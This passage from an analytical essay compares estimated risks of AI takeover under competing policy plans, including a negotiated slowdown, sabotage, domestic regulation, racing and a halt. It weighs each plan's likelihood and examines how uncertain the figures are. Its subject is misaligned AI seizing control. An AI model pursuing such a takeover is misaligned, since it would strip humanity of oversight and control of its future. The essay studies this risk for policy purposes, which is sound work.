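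Kokotajlo's 15 percent figure for "total catastrophe" is harder to reconcile with the supplement. The authors' individual estimates there of the risk of losing control under Plan A run from 19 to 30 percent. His figure is lower than all of them, although "total catastrophe" sounds like a broader category. He may have meant human extinction, in which case the figures would agree if between half and four fifths of takeovers killed everyone. Or he may have assumed that governments carried out the plan well. The supplement's range is safer to use because it is clear what it measures.

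Paul Christiano, who is outside the team, says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This is well below Lifland's 75 percent for racing. Christiano thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also attributes to Christiano a forecast of AI capabilities, a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year. If both figures applied and a takeover followed quickly, the risk of a takeover within the year would be about 17 percent.

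Barnett and Scher gave no probabilities for their four trajectories, but they preferred the halt. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* infers from their report that a halt is preferable because it depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding, though Barnett and Scher don't give this reason themselves. If every condition had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, a plan with three conditions would succeed 51 percent of the time and a plan with six only 26 percent. But counting conditions treats them all as equally hard. If an agreement between the United States and China had a 10 percent chance, a plan that required only that agreement would be less likely to succeed than the plan with six easier conditions.

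### How far the authors disagree

*AI 2040* has six authors, who differ most over spending the lead. The table gives each author's rough estimate of the risk of losing control in that case, and the chance each gives to racing.

| Author | Risk if the leader spends its lead | Chance that racing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | About 70% | 30% |
| Larsen | About 70% | 50% |
| Dean | About 50% | 30% |
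| Lifland | About 50% | 25% |
| Halstead | About a third | No estimate |
| Greenblatt | About 20% | 28% |

Lifland's 50 percent doesn't match the 60 percent in his comparison, or even the 55 percent he gives for domestic regulation. The figures come from different parts of *AI 2040* and may assume somewhat different versions of the plan. Still, his estimates of nearly the same thing differ by 5 to 10 points, which is a fair indication of how precise they are.

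Estimates of the risk under racing range almost as widely, from 45 percent for Greenblatt to 90 percent for Kokotajlo. The authors' estimates for the negotiated slowdown, their own plan, differ by only 11 points, so they agree much more closely about the risk of the plan than about the risk of going without it.

On Kokotajlo's figures, spending the lead would lower the risk from 90 to 70 percent, and the slowdown would lower it to 30 percent or less. A company that slowed down alone would achieve at most a third of the reduction an agreement could. On Greenblatt's figures, spending the lead would lower the risk from 45 to 20 percent. No author puts the slowdown's risk below 19 percent, so even the lowest estimate would make it only one point safer than spending the lead. Greenblatt may not hold that view, because the figures rest on different assumptions and in 2025 he gave a much lower risk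 for international cooperation. But anyone with numbers like these would have to recommend the slowdown mainly for other reasons, such as preventing a small group from gaining unchecked power.

### The halt's missing row

Lifland's comparison has no row for an indefinite halt, and the team counts it under "Other" when estimating what will happen. But the supplement lists it first among the plans that might compete with the slowdown. The team prefers the slowdown mainly because it doubts that a halt would last.

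A rough calculation can fill in the missing row. Suppose that a halt carries no risk of takeover while it lasts, and that development is safe if the halt lasts until safety researchers have finished their work. Suppose also that if the halt collapses sooner, a race follows, with the 75 percent risk that Lifland gives for Plan D. The overall risk of takeover is then 0.75 times the chance that the halt collapses before the safety work is finished.

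If the work takes ten years and the halt has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, the risk is 30 percent, about the same as Lifland's figure for the slowdown. If the work takes thirty years, the risk rises to 59 percent, which is higher than the figure for sabotage. With a 2 percent annual chance of collapse, the risk is 14 percent over ten years and 34 percent over thirty. The result depends heavily on how durable the agreement is, and supporters of the two plans disagree about that. The ten-year figures are generous to the halt because they assume that researchers could finish in that time without stronger AIs to work on.

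### Weighing each plan by its likelihood

Greenblatt's 2025 post considered the likelihood of each plan as well as its risk in deciding where people should put their effort. The *AI 2040* estimates allow a similar calculation. For each plan, one multiplies

chance that the plan happens × risk of losing control under it,

and the sum of the results is the overall risk.

The likelihoods in the next table are illustrative because the authors' estimates for most plans are reported as a range. The table uses the average of the five estimates for racing, 33 percent, and a figure near the middle of the range for each of the other named plans. That leaves 15 percent for everything else, including a halt. The risk in that remainder could be as low as the slowdown's or as high as racing's.

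| Course | Likelihood | Risk of losing control | Added to overall risk | Added to the chance of keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated slowdown | 9% | 28% | 2.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Sabotage | 12% | 50% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Domestic regulation | 16% | 55% | 8.8 points | 7.2 points |
| Spending the lead | 15% | 60% | 9 points | 6 points |
| Racing | 33% | 75% | 24.8 points | 8.3 points |
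| Everything else | 15% | 28–75% | 4–11 points | 4–11 points |
| Total | 100% | | 55–62% | 38–45% |

On these assumptions, the overall risk of losing control is between 55 and 62 percent, and racing accounts for at least two fifths of it. Using the interview's figures for the adoption of Plan A would change the total only modestly. If the likelihood of the slowdown rose from 9 to 20 percent and the likelihood of racing fell by the same amount, the overall risk would fall by about five percentage points.

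According to Qubit, the team's members put the chance that misaligned AI will cause literal human extinction at 10 to 30 percent. Combined with the total above, this would mean that between about a sixth and about half of takeovers end in extinction. In an online discussion of the plans, one participant thought that an AI which cared even slightly about people might leave them the Earth, since it would give up so little by doing so. The participant still regarded that outcome as an existential catastrophe. Someone who worries only about survival would therefore read the comparison quite differently from someone who wants people to keep control of their future.

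### Why the safest plan may not be the best target

Moving one percentage point of likelihood from racing to a safer plan lowers the overall risk by a hundredth of the difference between the two plans' risks. The table shows this reduction and the matching rise in the chance of a great future.

| One point moves from racing to | Fall in overall risk | Rise in the chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|
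| Spending the lead | 0.15 points | 0.10 points |
| Domestic regulation | 0.20 points | 0.15 points |
| Sabotage | 0.25 points | 0.15 points |
| Negotiated slowdown | 0.47 points | 0.32 points |

Moving one point to the slowdown reduces the overall risk about as much as moving three points to spending the lead. But the slowdown needs two rival governments to agree, while a single company can decide to spend its lead. If the same people and money could move either one point to the slowdown or four points to spending the lead, the second would reduce the overall risk more, by 0.6 points instead of 0.47.

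People can also lower the overall risk by making a likely plan safer, without changing which plan happens. Racing has a 33 percent likelihood, so cutting the risk under racing by one point lowers the overall risk by 0.33 points. A one-point cut in the risk under the slowdown lowers it by only 0.09 points. A safety method that cut the risk under racing from 75 to 70 percent would therefore lower the overall risk as much as moving 3.5 points of likelihood from racing to the slowdown. This is the main reason Greenblatt could rate Plan A by far the safest and still advise most people to work on Plans C and D.

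Scott Alexander uses similar reasoning to argue against companies stopping unilaterally. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander doubts that a global pause will happen, so he expects a large portion of humanity's successes to come from the other plans. The illustrative figures are consistent with this view, since sabotage, domestic regulation, spending the lead and racing together account for 61 to 73 percent of the futures in which people keep control.

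Alexander adds that campaigning for an agreement can make the other plans more dangerous. Suppose a campaign shifts two percentage points of probability from racing to the slowdown, which lowers the overall risk by 0.94 points, but also persuades many safety researchers to leave AI companies. If their departure raises the risk under the four other plans by one point, the campaign still does slightly more good than harm, but a two-point rise would make it harmful overall. Mowshowitz rejects this argument, and nobody has measured the harm it depends on.

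Low odds aren't a decisive reason to abandon the slowdown either. Kokotajlo, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, thinks it is still good to recommend what would work even if the audience probably won't listen. The calculation supports him if someone can raise the odds. A plan with a 9 percent likelihood may be easier to make more likely than one with no chance, and each percentage point gained there is worth more than anywhere else in the table.

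### How far to trust the numbers

These estimates are opinions about unprecedented events, so nobody can check a 28 percent risk against a record of past takeovers. The AI Futures Project compares predicting its policy's effects to predicting how best to fight a third world war, but says past cases are even less help with AI. It still thinks the attempt is valuable, as military exercises are, and asks critics to compare its plan with the best existing alternative instead of an imagined one that requires no hard choices.

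Even if the slowdown were 20 points riskier than Lifland thinks and racing 20 points safer, the slowdown would still be safer, with a risk of 48 percent against 55. The order of sabotage, domestic regulation and spending the lead is much less certain, because errors of three points in opposite directions would be enough to reverse any neighbouring pair.

A single percentage also doesn't show how much the risk depends on the difficulty of alignment. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, moderately hard or very hard. The risk under the slowdown might be 2, 12 and 70 percent in the three cases, and the risk under racing 30, 95 and 100 percent. The averages are then 28 and 75 percent, as in Lifland's comparison. But the slowdown lowers the risk by 83 percentage points if alignment is moderately hard, and by only about 30 in the other two cases. Someone who was sure that alignment was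 easy, or sure that it was very hard, would therefore have less reason to accept the slowdown's drawbacks than someone who relied on the average difference of 47 points.

A median can also conceal a large minority of failures. *AI 2040* describes governments carrying out the slowdown successfully, if imperfectly. Lifland also allows for worse attempts, but the median may not reflect how badly they turn out. Suppose that 60 percent of attempts produced a lasting agreement with a 28 percent risk, and the rest collapsed into an even faster race with an 85 percent risk. The median would still be 28 percent, but the average would be 51 percent, about the same as Lifland's figure for sabotage. The medians for the other plans could hide failures too, so this doesn't show that the slowdown compares less favorably with them than the estimates suggest. But the weighted totals above, which strictly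 require averages, may be too low.

Objections to the plan's design therefore bear on its risk estimate. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that an attempt at Plan A would fail to achieve its authors' goals. On the figures just used, an attempt would still be safer than racing if it had more than an 18 percent chance of producing a lasting agreement, but it would need a chance of about 53 percent to be safer than domestic regulation. A critic could accept that the slowdown is better than racing and still prefer to start with domestic regulation.

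The main measure barely accounts for war. If a nuclear war destroyed the world's data centres before anyone built a superintelligence, the estimate would count this as a success because there would have been no AI takeover. That may be why sabotage looks 5 points safer than domestic regulation, although the team thinks sabotage carries a high risk of war. The two options have the same estimated chance of a great future, which should take war into account. That makes it the better measure in Lifland's comparison for choosing between them, even though "great" is a looser standard than keeping control.

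Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that the economy could grow by 50 percent in a year, as it does in the scenario. Slower growth would not necessarily affect the risk of losing control, but it would shrink the dividends paid to citizens and so might make a great future less likely than estimated.

Nearly all the figures come from six people who co-wrote one document. Greenblatt's 2025 estimates and Kokotajlo's interview are not independent checks on the supplement, because both men helped to write *AI 2040*. Averaging the six people's opinions can reduce individual errors but not shared ones. There may also be a selection effect. The participant in the online discussion had the impression that supporters of the slowdown usually expect things to go fairly well if humanity makes a reasonable good-faith attempt. People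 who didn't expect this would be less likely to spend months designing such a plan. Christiano's coin flip and MacAskill's range of 1 to 40 percent for an AI takeover come from outside the team, but neither man has published estimates for each of these plans. A better test would be to have people with different views of AI estimate the risks of the same plans under the same definitions.

The loudest objection to *AI 2040*, and in Mowshowitz's view one of the best, is that superintelligence isn't coming soon. Joshua Saxe asks why people haven't learned from the failed prediction that AI would replace radiologists. The AI Futures Project replies that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. The comparison can't settle this dispute because its estimates assume that takeoff begins around 2030. Suppose superintelligence has only a 20 percent chance of arriving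 while an agreement could last, and there is no takeover risk otherwise. Moving one percentage point of probability from racing to the slowdown would then lower the overall risk by 0.09 percentage points instead of 0.47. The inspections would cost just as much, and governments would have to start paying for them years before they knew whether the danger was real.
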